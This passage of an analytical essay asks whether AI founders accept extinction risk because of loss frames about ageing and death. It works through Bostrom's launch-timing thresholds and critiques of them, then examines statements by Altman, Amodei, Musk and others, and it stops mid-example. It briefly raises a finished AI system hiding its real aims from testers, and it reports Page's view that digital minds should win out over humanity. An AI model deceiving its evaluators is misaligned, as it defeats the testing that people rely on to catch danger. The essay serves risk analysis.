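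Researchers could do the same with patients' own survival by randomly giving patients with similar prognoses one of two descriptions of the 18-month choice. One description would count the months each treatment adds, and the other would count the months each treatment takes away from three years, the best possible result. Both would state how long the patient would live under each possible outcome, so that nobody could mistake them for different offers. The two groups would have about the same time left, beliefs and plans, so if more patients gambled under the second description, the loss frame would be the cause.

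Even if the descriptions made no difference, the loss frame could still affect patients' choices, because patients may compare outcomes with their former health whatever the form says. A follow-up could test this by asking the same patients to choose soon after diagnosis and again some months later. If reference points adjust slowly, as Rasiel and colleagues argued, patients should become more cautious as they get used to the diagnosis. If they gamble because they have little to lose, they should become bolder as they have less time left to live. The researchers would have to compare only patients who answered both times, since those who died in between may have been bolder or more cautious from the start.

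### Willingness to take risks falls with age

Surveys find less risk-taking among older people, even though everyone loses expected years of life by growing older, which suggests that this loss alone does not make people bolder. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) used Dutch surveys from 1993 to 2011 and German ones from 2004 to 2011, with about 156,000 responses in total. The Dutch questions were about investments, and the German question was about people's general willingness to take risks.

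In both countries, willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations with each year of age, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The drop over ten years was about half the size of the gap between men and women. The decline was steady until about 65 and slower after that.

Comparing old and young people at one time could confuse age with generation, since someone who grew up in hard times may always have been cautious. Dohmen and colleagues controlled for birth year and the state of the economy. They also followed the same people over time and still found that willingness to take risks declined, though by less in the Dutch data. A separate German experiment with real-money lotteries showed a similar age pattern, so the decline is not just a change in how people describe themselves.

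A shorter future also did not seem to explain the age pattern, which hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how often people thought about the next one, five and ten years. This is weak evidence about people near death, because most participants were under 60 and probably had decades to live.

*Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023) extends the finding to 187,733 people in 19 countries. Willingness to take risks fell with age, both overall and in money, driving, recreation, work and health, although the decline varied considerably between samples. Josef, Richter and colleagues studied different kinds of risk among German adults in *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Lifespan* (2016). According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age*, the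 decline was steepest in work and recreation and almost absent in social life.

Ageing alone therefore does not seem to make people bolder, and a founder willing to take larger risks at 60 than at 30 goes against the usual trend. But the surveys asked about shares, jobs and driving, none of which could undo ageing. Because of the break-even effect, an older person might avoid the stock market yet accept a dangerous treatment that promised to restore youth.

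A healthy founder of 50 may have about 30 years left, which is the span the Rotterdam students imagined. That makes the students a closer comparison than cancer patients with 18 months left. The students did not gamble to avoid losing years. But they had been asked to treat 30 years as normal, and a founder who expects technology to end ageing may regard 30 years as a small part of what they stand to lose.

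## Bostrom's calculation that takes death as the baseline

A founder who reasons like a patient with a fatal illness is not necessarily making a mistake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates when the gamble of building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be worth taking for everyone now alive. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, which in this case is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive have only a few decades left.

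Bostrom compares developing AGI to having a risky operation for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He thinks other writers' comparison to Russian roulette is misleading, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play. He expects that a superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing if it did what people want. His calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective.

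### The 97 per cent rule

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once, while after a successful one everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. If that rate stays constant, life expectancy is about 1,400 years (one divided by the rate).

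Let x be the chance of failure. Launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. So launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

This is the rule 1 − T/L that applied to the patient considering a dangerous operation, now applied to all of humanity. The risk threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 per cent.

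Bostrom also allows for a better life after success. If each later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent with 1,400 years and to 66.7 per cent with 60. If each is worth ten times as much, the thresholds rise to 99.7 and 93.3 per cent.

The x in this rule is the chance that everyone dies, not the chance that the system turns out to have the wrong goals. Bostrom thinks many people might survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher still, perhaps as high as 100 per cent. But some survivors might be worse off than if they had died, and the rule does not account for this because death is the worst outcome it includes.

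### Why the rule needs no loss frame

The calculation doesn't need a loss frame, even though treating death as the baseline sounds like one. Suppose someone measured losses from 1,400 years. Never launching would then lose 1,360 years for certain, and launching would lose 1,400 years with chance x. Launching is better if 1,400x is less than 1,360, which again gives a threshold of 97.1 per cent. The reference point makes no difference because every year counts equally, whether a person sees it as a gain or as a loss avoided.

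A founder who accepts a high risk on these grounds could therefore be making a sound calculation, if the assumptions are right. A loss frame would be something extra. Tversky and Kahneman's value function, with the odds at face value, can illustrate how much it might add. In the 20-year case, someone who measures from the 40 years they have compares no change with a chance p of losing 40 years and a chance 1 − p of gaining 20. They are indifferent when

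(1 − p) × 20^0.88 = p × 2.25 × 40^0.88

which gives a threshold of 19.5 per cent. Someone who measures from the 60 years they hope for sees the safe option as a certain loss of 20 years and the gamble as a chance p of losing 60. For them, the threshold is (20/60)^0.88, or 38 per cent. The same steps give the figures for the larger prize:

| How the person judges the outcomes | Success brings 60 years | Success brings 1,400 years |
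|---|---|---|
| By average years of life | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| From the 40 years they have | 19.5% | 90.8% |
| From the years they hope for | 38.0% | 97.5% |

With the smaller prize, moving the reference point nearly doubles the threshold, raising it above the risk at which the gamble stops increasing life expectancy. At a 36 per cent risk, the person with high hopes would still accept, even though launching would cut their life expectancy from 40 years to 38.4. With the larger prize, the reference point hardly matters, because 1,400 years outweighs almost any dislike of loss. So a loss frame would make the most difference to a founder who expects AGI to bring useful but limited medical progress.

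These figures are only an illustration, because the value function comes from gambles over money. For years of life, the Rotterdam students had a median loss-aversion factor of 1.18, not 2.25. With that factor and no diminishing sensitivity, the two thresholds in the 20-year case would be about 30 and 33 per cent. The students were also cautious about losing years, which would lower the second threshold, so for people like them the loss frame might add almost nothing to the threshold.

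### How long to wait for safer technology

Developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that each year this work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk, while 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes.

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom solves for the waiting time that gives the highest life expectancy. His solution implies that waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

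p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and p* is 18.6 per cent. At that level, another year of work would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. In the same year, 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes. About four in five of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would also lose about two per cent of people. Once the risk falls below p*, waiting loses more years of life than it saves.

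Someone who starts from a 50 per cent risk should therefore wait 9.4 years, someone who starts from 20 per cent should wait eight months, and someone who starts from 5 per cent should launch immediately. If safety work halves the risk every year, even a 5 per cent risk justifies a wait of seven months, but a 50 per cent risk justifies only 3.9 years, because the risk falls so quickly. If safety work achieves nothing, the choice is again between launching now and never launching. The wait is longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but real.

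Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that all years are equal. To reflect that many people care less about the distant future, he discounts later years by 3 per cent a year. He also assumes that life after success is twice as good as life now. Finally, he gives extra years diminishing value, so that ten more years matter more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390 left. To do this, he raises each total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics.

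The table adds these changes one at a time. The waits are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. The other figures follow from Bostrom's formulas.

| Assumptions | Risk threshold, now or never | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Risk left after the longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
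| Later years discounted | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years also worth less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Bostrom concludes that these changes shift the best date without overturning the basic result, which is a fair description of the waits. But discounting alone cuts the now-or-never threshold of 97 per cent by more than half, because it makes 1,400 years worth only about 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth 18. The 97 per cent figure therefore applies to people who care as much about the year 3000 as about next year.

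The allowance for diminishing value is also fairly weak. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. With his exponent and no discounting, a person would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 per cent chance of death for the same doubling. The exponent is based on estimates for lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how people would value a ninth century of life.

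### Why he favours a short pause before deployment

Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress at that point, followed by slower gains as researchers use up the easy improvements. The best time to pause is therefore after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely.

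In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and an immediate launch would carry a 50 per cent risk. Safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives, bringing it down to 39 per cent. The rate then rises to 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months, which reduces the risk to 27 per cent. A year at 25 per cent brings it to 20 per cent. The rate then returns to 5 per cent a year, so another year would remove only about one percentage point.

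The best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years and then launch. If the starting risk is 5 per cent, the best pause is under four months, and at 1 per cent it is best not to pause at all. Under Bostrom's calculation, launching can be the best choice even while the risk is still high. In the 50 per cent case, developers would launch with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

The same reasoning can favour hurrying towards AGI and then pausing before launch, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the developers in this scenario could have AGI immediately, they would do best to take it and pause for 1.3 years. They would launch five years sooner, at a risk of 26 per cent instead of 20.

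This advice depends on the burst of progress, and Bostrom's rates are only illustrative. If a finished system could hide its real aims from its testers, they might learn much less in the months after its arrival than he assumes. Hurrying would then have brought the danger closer without making it easier to study.

Bostrom also considers developers who don't know the risk and have to learn about it from tests that a dangerous system usually fails. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. He points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their plans. A founder made overconfident by past success may be tempted to explain away a failed test.

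Bostrom is wary of government-imposed pauses because they could drive research underground or into the military, or become a permanent ban. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its head start to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months, shorter than the best pause in many of his scenarios.

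### Who should want to hurry

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. An old person may die while waiting for a safer system. A person with a hard life has less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as some moral theories recommend, the best launch date for society also moves earlier.

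A founder's age and fortune therefore have opposite effects on how much risk the founder should accept. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to four people who discount later years by 3 per cent and expect safety work to remove 10 per cent of the risk each year. Each figure is the risk at which the person should stop waiting and launch.

| Years left without AGI | Life after success no better | Life after success twice as good |
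|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 25% |
| 20 | 27% | 35% |

A 45-year-old billionaire who already lives about as well as anyone can might belong in the top left corner of the table, and a poor 65-year-old man in the bottom right. As the billionaire ages, he moves down the left-hand column. With 20 years left, he should accept slightly more risk than a younger person whose life AGI would make twice as good. Aging would make him bolder even if his reference point and his beliefs about the danger stayed the same, although in surveys, willingness to take ordinary risks falls with age.

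In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones explains more fully why wealth should make people careful. He starts from an estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or six times their annual spending. As people get richer, each extra dollar means less to them, but they have a better life to lose. With a standard degree of risk aversion, someone who spends ten times the average would value a year of life at 69 times their own annual spending. Jones therefore expects the rich to be much less willing than the poor to gamble their lives on higher living standards. In his model, an AI that raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year would justify at most a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction. Even unlimited consumption would raise that threshold only to 7.1 per cent. But if the fast-growth AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy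 from 100 to 200 years, the threshold would be 29 per cent, because added years don't lose their value the way added dollars do.

This effect of wealth works against the house-money effect. A founder who wants AGI mainly for the money should become more cautious as the fortune grows, but one who wants it for a longer life still has a reason to gamble after becoming rich, because money can't yet stop ageing.

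Bostrom warns that people's stated wishes may not match these interests. People may disagree about the risk, care about their grandchildren, or want AGI sooner for glory, profit or influence. Those last three motives apply especially to founders and could outweigh the caution that wealth would otherwise bring.

There is also reason to doubt that people in poor health have less to lose. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses it to answer the view that life beyond about 70 adds little, but it also suggests that many sick people value their present life almost as highly as a healthy one. If so, poor health gives them less reason to gamble than an outsider would suppose, though having less time left to live would still give them some reason.

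### Future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's new calculation leaves out nearly everyone who matters, because it gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish the view that the interests of future generations should guide present choices. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely.

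Giving up a little life expectancy for the sake of people who might come later would change the result considerably. In the example above, with a 50 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent progress a year, people who count only their own years should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 per cent. If they waited 20 years instead, they would cut the risk by two thirds, to 6 per cent, and their life expectancy by roughly a tenth, from about 910 years to about 813.

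Bostrom has replied to critics that he endorses the person-affecting perspective only as one part of a more complicated ethics, and that he thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also observes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. In the paper, he declines to recommend any policy. Haggstrom calls such reservations a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the other for later.

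The reply works better for some uses of the calculation than for others. The calculation counts extinction only as the death of the people now alive, so it is a badly incomplete guide to what humanity should do, and Bostrom does not claim otherwise. But it leaves out very little as a description of what a self-interested founder might want, because such a founder would ignore future generations too.

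Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation describes what living people want for themselves. He guesses, without survey evidence, that most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but argues that it roughly cancels out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. This argument leaves out other things people care about, such as whether humanity continues or whether the world remains one they understand.

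The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient decides about her own body, and a surgeon who operated on an entire city without asking would be a criminal even if the odds were good. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. Even if a founder correctly calculates that the gamble is good for him, that doesn't show he may take it for eight billion other people.

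### A 97 per cent chance that all die, or the certain death of 97 per cent

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years per person, compared with 40 without a launch, so launching is better under the simple rule. Hardly anyone would think this right, and the critics argue that the original gamble, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, is worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild and have descendants.

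Bostrom answered that the simple rule identifies when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when its risk would be acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. Certain death for most people would also leave only a few with enormously long lives, and some people care about unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

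These replies give reasons to find the certain deaths worse than the gamble, but they don't show that the gamble is good. The more elaborate models have the same problem, since they still treat a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of one person in five. Jones also makes this simplification, but acknowledges that many people instinctively treat the two differently and that this could justify lower thresholds.

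For any one person, though, the two cases carry the same 97 per cent chance of dying, so a founder who thinks only about personal survival has no reason to distinguish them. The objection therefore shows how far a calculation of personal risk can depart from ordinary morality, even when the founder's life is at stake along with everyone else's.

### Medical progress without superintelligence

The simple rule also assumes that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer than people do now. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing could greatly change the best launch date. He suggests that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a very safe launch. Waiting those 50 years would add less risk of death than waiting ten years at present death rates.

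He also works through a case in which the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old just as AGI becomes available. In the five-year scenario with a 50 per cent starting risk, the best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. His main results therefore assume that medicine barely improves without superintelligence.

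Bostrom has replied that research on ageing has been slow and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. He agrees that progress on ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, and he thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also warns that civilisation could collapse during a long delay. But he has not put a probability on any of this.

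Expecting even moderate medical progress would justify a longer wait. Someone who expects to live another 100 years without superintelligence, and whose other assumptions match the undiscounted example, should wait until the risk has fallen to about 8 per cent instead of 19. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, that would take 17 years instead of nine. Rich founders would probably be among the first to get any new treatment, so they have more reason than most people to wait for it, and they can pay for the research.

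## What AI founders have said about ageing and death

Some AI founders pay for research on ageing, and several have spoken publicly about death. Their statements may not be enough to identify their reference point, which could be their own death, other people's deaths or the prospect of missing the arrival of AGI. For example, a founder who says that delay will lead to more deaths may think of a world without disease as normal and see every death today as a loss, or may accept today's deaths as normal and see a cure as a gain.

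The size of the risk a founder accepts is better evidence. By Bostrom's simple rule, a founder with 40 years left who expects AGI to add 20 more gains life expectancy only if the risk of catastrophe is below 33 per cent. Accepting a 40 per cent risk would need another explanation, such as a loss frame. To apply this test, a researcher needs one person's estimates of the chance of catastrophe and the size of the benefit, and the highest risk that person would accept. None of the founders gives all three in the interviews below.

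### Altman's investment in Retro Biosciences

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, provided the entire $180 million that launched Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life (MIT Technology Review, *The Download*, 2023). *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million* (Prakash, 2023) dates the investment to 2021, when Altman also put $375 million into the fusion company Helion Energy. Altman said "all my liquid net worth" had gone into the two companies. He reportedly takes metformin, a diabetes drug that some people believe slows ageing. By 2018 he had also paid a $10,000 deposit to Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains so that computers could one day run their minds.

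These choices suggest that Altman would like to live longer, but they reveal little about his attitude to risk. He put twice as much into fusion as into ageing. Rich people who don't run AI companies also fund this research. Marcus lists Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and co-founded the longevity company NewLimit. Altman may also have wanted to help other people, since Retro said it aimed to "reduce human misery" when it sought another $1 billion, partly from him, according to Fortune (2025).

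If Retro succeeded, Altman would have less reason to gamble on AGI. For the founder in the example above, ten more years of life from ordinary medicine would cut the highest risk worth taking from 33 to 17 per cent, if AGI still brought 60 years in total. But for someone who expects AGI to bring 1,400 years, the figure would hardly change.

Altman can't count on that success yet. Inc. Russia reported in August 2026 that Retro was enlarging the first trial of one drug from 76 to 108 healthy volunteers and had no evidence yet that the drug helped patients. A month later, International Business Times' *Can AI Help Reverse Aging?* noted that no therapy had been shown to extend healthy human life. It also reported that OpenAI and Retro had used a specialised AI model to redesign proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory tests, the new versions raised markers of that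 change more than fiftyfold. So AI well short of superintelligence may already be speeding up research on ageing, as Bostrom thought it might.

### Altman's son and the red button

Altman came closer to stating a risk threshold at the TED conference on 11 April 2025, two months after his son was born. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman to imagine a button that would probably give his son an unbelievably good life but had a 10 per cent chance of destroying him. In The Singju Post's transcript, Altman says that he would not press it "in the literal case", and that he doesn't feel he is doing anything like that with his work.

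His refusal is stronger than it may sound. A parent who cared only about the average result would press the button if the better life were worth at least 11 per cent more than an ordinary one, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. Even with a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 and no diminishing sensitivity, the better life would need to be worth only 25 per cent more. Altman presumably thinks an unbelievable life is worth more than that. He seems to think he has no right to gamble with his son's present prospects, which is the opposite of a loss frame. But almost any parent would give the same answer in front of an audience.

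If Altman would refuse a 10 per cent risk to his son, he needs some reason to think that building AGI is different. He may believe the danger is much smaller. He may also believe that declining to build AGI would not keep his son safe, as leaving Anderson's button alone would, because others would still build AGI. He told Anderson that AI "is going to happen" and compared it to a discovery in fundamental physics, which fits the second reason.

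Altman also denied that fatherhood had changed his attitude to catastrophe. He said he had cared about not destroying the world before and added, "I didn't need a kid for that part." In an interview with Bloomberg that June, he said fatherhood had "totally rewired all of my priorities". But when asked about AI, he said he had wanted to get it right before and still did (Smith, 2025, *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now*). These statements are weak evidence that his risk threshold stayed the same. He gave no figure for the danger before or after the birth, and the head of an AI company would be unlikely to admit that he had been careless before he had a child.

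### Amodei and his father's illness

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a personal account of why speed matters. His father died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness. Amodei then moved from theoretical physics to biology, and later to AI because he thought the problems of biology were too complex for people to solve alone. In July 2025 he told the technology newsletter Big Technology that within four years of his father's death, a breakthrough had turned the illness from 50 per cent fatal to 95 per cent curable.

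On those figures, 50 of every 100 patients died before the breakthrough and five died afterwards, so the new treatment would have saved nine in ten of the patients who died under the old one. Amodei said that the scientist who found the cure had saved many people but "could have saved even more".

In this story, Amodei's baseline concerns other people's deaths. He compares what happened with a world in which the cure arrived a few years earlier. That could be a loss frame, in which he feels every year of delay as lives lost, but it is also an accurate claim about the benefits of an earlier cure. Someone who has watched a disease become curable just too late has learned how much a few years can matter, and could use that knowledge in a sound calculation.

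Amodei also stressed the dangers of AI in the same interview. He said he got "really angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, and that he warned about the risk "so that we don't have to slow down". In Lichtenberg (2025), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, he says he feels obliged to warn people because the world could be so good if they get everything right. When Big Technology asked whether his hopes might blind him to the risk of losing control of AI, he denied it and said Anthropic had got better at controlling its models with each release. A founder willing to accept any risk for a cure would have little reason to dwell on the dangers, although the warnings also help Anthropic present itself as the careful company.

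He has also said that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation "might be somewhere between 10 and 25 percent", as quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He immediately restated this as a 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything goes fine, which expresses the same odds but draws attention to what could be gained.

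In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow its pace. A change in what he believed about the danger, or about what rivals would agree to, explains this better than his father's death 20 years earlier. If the death had fixed his attitude to delay, his position on speed should not have changed much.

### Musk's wish to be alive to see it

Elon Musk has made the remark that sounds most like a gambler's. At the launch of his company's chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity. He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, also quotes him calling the speed of progress "a little terrifying".

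The loss Musk describes is missing the event, and curiosity is the simplest reading. Curiosity can raise a risk threshold without any shift in the reference point, because the curious person gets something even from a bad outcome. Suppose someone has T years left, success would give them L years, and seeing AGI arrive is worth as much to them as c extra years, however it turns out. The gamble is then worth taking up to a risk of

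1 − (T − c)/L

Suppose someone has 40 years left to live without AGI and would have 60 if it succeeded. If they care only about their expected years of life, they would accept up to a 33 per cent risk of AGI killing them. If seeing AGI arrive, whatever the outcome, is worth five years of life to them, that limit rises to 42 per cent.

But curiosity gave Musk little reason to hurry. In October 2024 he predicted that within a year or two AI would be able to do anything a person can. He was 54 when he spoke at the Grok launch, so he would probably have lived to see it even after a ten-year delay. His remark may just mean that he would rather see a frightening future than die before it comes.

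He made that prediction at an investment conference in Riyadh, where he also said that AI was "most likely going to be great" but had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of going bad. That estimate may be too low, because Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, notes that Musk's company xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, and that he calls himself "pathologically optimistic". Musk did not define "goes bad", but even if he meant that everyone would die, 20 per cent is below the threshold in the example without curiosity, so he could accept that risk without a loss frame.

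A founder who saw his own ageing as the loss to be avoided would presumably want to live much longer. In 2022 Musk said he did not think people should try to live for a very long time, because most people never change their minds and society would stagnate. Soha's *Elon Musk tuyên chiến với "quy luật tự nhiên"*, a Vietnamese article from October 2026, reports that he described ageing as a biological program that engineers could rewrite, but does not say when or where. Thinking that engineers could do this does not mean he wants it for himself.

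Musk's other statements from late 2026 are about AI's power more than his own life. In October he told the writer Walter Isaacson that AI would eventually control itself and that not even rich people would control it, according to TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*. He also suggested that companies ask their rivals to test new models before release. On a podcast on 1 December, he said he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*. He doesn't give his own death as a reason to take a risk in any of these remarks.

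### Page, Hassabis and Ellison

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, fits the theory only in part. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) recounts that he set up Calico, a company that studies ageing, in 2013. He also seemed willing to accept the end of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares quote an account of his falling-out with Musk, in which Page says that many kinds of intelligence will one day compete for resources and the best will win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours people over digital life. Page based this argument on the worth of digital minds, not on the prospect of a longer life for himself.

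Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks about curing other people's illnesses. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within the next decade or so. He had also signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

His co-founder Shane Legg has put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". For the founder with 20 years to gain, a 5 per cent risk would be an excellent bet and a 50 per cent risk a terrible one, so Legg's estimate is too vague to show whether he accepts more risk than he should.

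Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle supplies data centres to AI developers, has spoken more directly about death than any of the AI founders. "Death has never made any sense to me," he told his biographer Mike Wilson in the 1990s. He treats death as what is wrong with the world, which is a very clear loss frame. He acted on this view for years by giving money to biologists, though his foundation stopped making new grants for research on ageing in 2013. So a person can see death as an intolerable loss and respond with ordinary philanthropy, without putting anyone in danger.

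### Why else people build what they think is dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares give several explanations for the founders' behaviour, none of which depends on a fear of ageing. They point out that inventors have often harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian who built a rocket car and a rocket plane in the 1920s, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, a champion of leaded petrol, got lead poisoning from the substance he insisted was safe. Isaac Newton damaged his health with mercury during decades of alchemy.

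These stories show that a threat to an inventor's own life does not guarantee caution. They can't show how often inventors ignore such a threat, because there are no such stories about those who stopped in time. Midgley and Newton thought their materials were safe, or at least behaved as if they did. But some AI founders say openly that their work might kill everyone, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for further causes of their risk-taking.

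One possible explanation for founders' tolerance of risk is that people get used to danger. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent is 10,000 to 25,000 times higher, yet AI researchers discuss such numbers casually. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to anaesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted a death rate about a hundred times higher than today's. That rate looked good compared with those of other medical procedures, and it fell after anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards. This is also a reference-point effect, but the reference point is the level of danger people consider normal rather than their wealth or health. A founder surrounded by people who expect a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe may feel careful accepting a 15 per cent chance.

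Optimism is another possible reason AI founders accept the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think founders underestimate it because the head of a bold start-up is likely to overestimate the company's chances. That is a mistaken belief about the odds, like the overconfidence of chief executives who keep buying companies. They also suspect that many founders don't really believe what they say. A founder can accept an argument that AI might kill everyone without picturing the deaths of their own friends and children, and so may quote a 20 per cent risk but behave as if it were close to zero.

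Selection could produce the same result without changing anyone's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who fully believed in the danger in 2015 did not start AI companies, so the founders are the ones who had found a way to feel comfortable. Musk may have had another reason for joining in. In June 2025 he said he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. If he was right that he couldn't prevent it, taking part added little to the risk and gave him some influence.

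Yudkowsky and Soares admit that much of this is informed guesswork. They know some of the people involved and had warned many of them in person, but they also firmly oppose building superintelligence. Their explanations still fit most of the founders' statements at least as well as a loss frame does.

### What would count as evidence

A researcher could look for a loss frame by checking whether a founder's risk threshold changes after an event that makes death more vivid, while the founder's estimates of the danger and the benefits stay the same. But some of these events should also change the threshold of a founder who is calculating soundly:

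| Event | Sound calculation | Shifted reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Growing older | Bolder, with fewer years to lose | Bolder, if the founder still measures from a life without ageing |
| Serious illness | Bolder while the prognosis is poor | Boldest soon after the diagnosis, then more cautious as it comes to feel normal |
| Death of a parent | No change, unless it teaches the founder something about medicine | Bolder, if an early death now seems the loss to avoid |
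| Birth of a child | More cautious, with another long life at stake | More cautious, if the child's present life becomes the reference point |

Bereavement is the most useful of these events for telling the two explanations apart, because a parent's death usually doesn't change how long the founder can expect to live. Age and parenthood are poor tests because both explanations predict the same change.

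The founders' statements contain no such evidence. Altman compared himself before and after his son's birth, but only in general terms and from memory. Amodei's bereavement came years before he worked on AI, so he had no earlier threshold to compare, and he learned from it how quickly a disease can become curable. Musk's willingness to build AI changed, but he attributed the change to a new belief about what others would do.

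AI founders are too few for a good study, but AI companies employ thousands of people who face a similar choice. Researchers could ask them every year, in confidence, for the three figures: the chance of catastrophe, the years of life that success would add, and the highest risk they would accept. They could then compare employees who lost a parent that year with colleagues of the same age who did not. Accidental deaths would be especially informative, because they reveal little about what medicine could do. If the highest risk that bereaved employees would accept rose while their other two answers stayed the same, and then drifted back over the next few years, the most likely cause would be a shifted reference point.

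## Losing to a rival as the baseline

Altman and Musk have both said that other people would build advanced AI whether or not they did. A founder who believes this may treat winning the race as the neutral outcome. Second place would then feel like a loss, even if it left the founder richer and safer than they are today.

Suppose a founder can either race a rival or let the rival go first. Second place is worth a sure 40 to her, in arbitrary units. Racing gives her an even chance of leadership, worth 100, or of a failure that costs her 30, so it is worth 35 on average. Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with the odds at face value, gives these scores:

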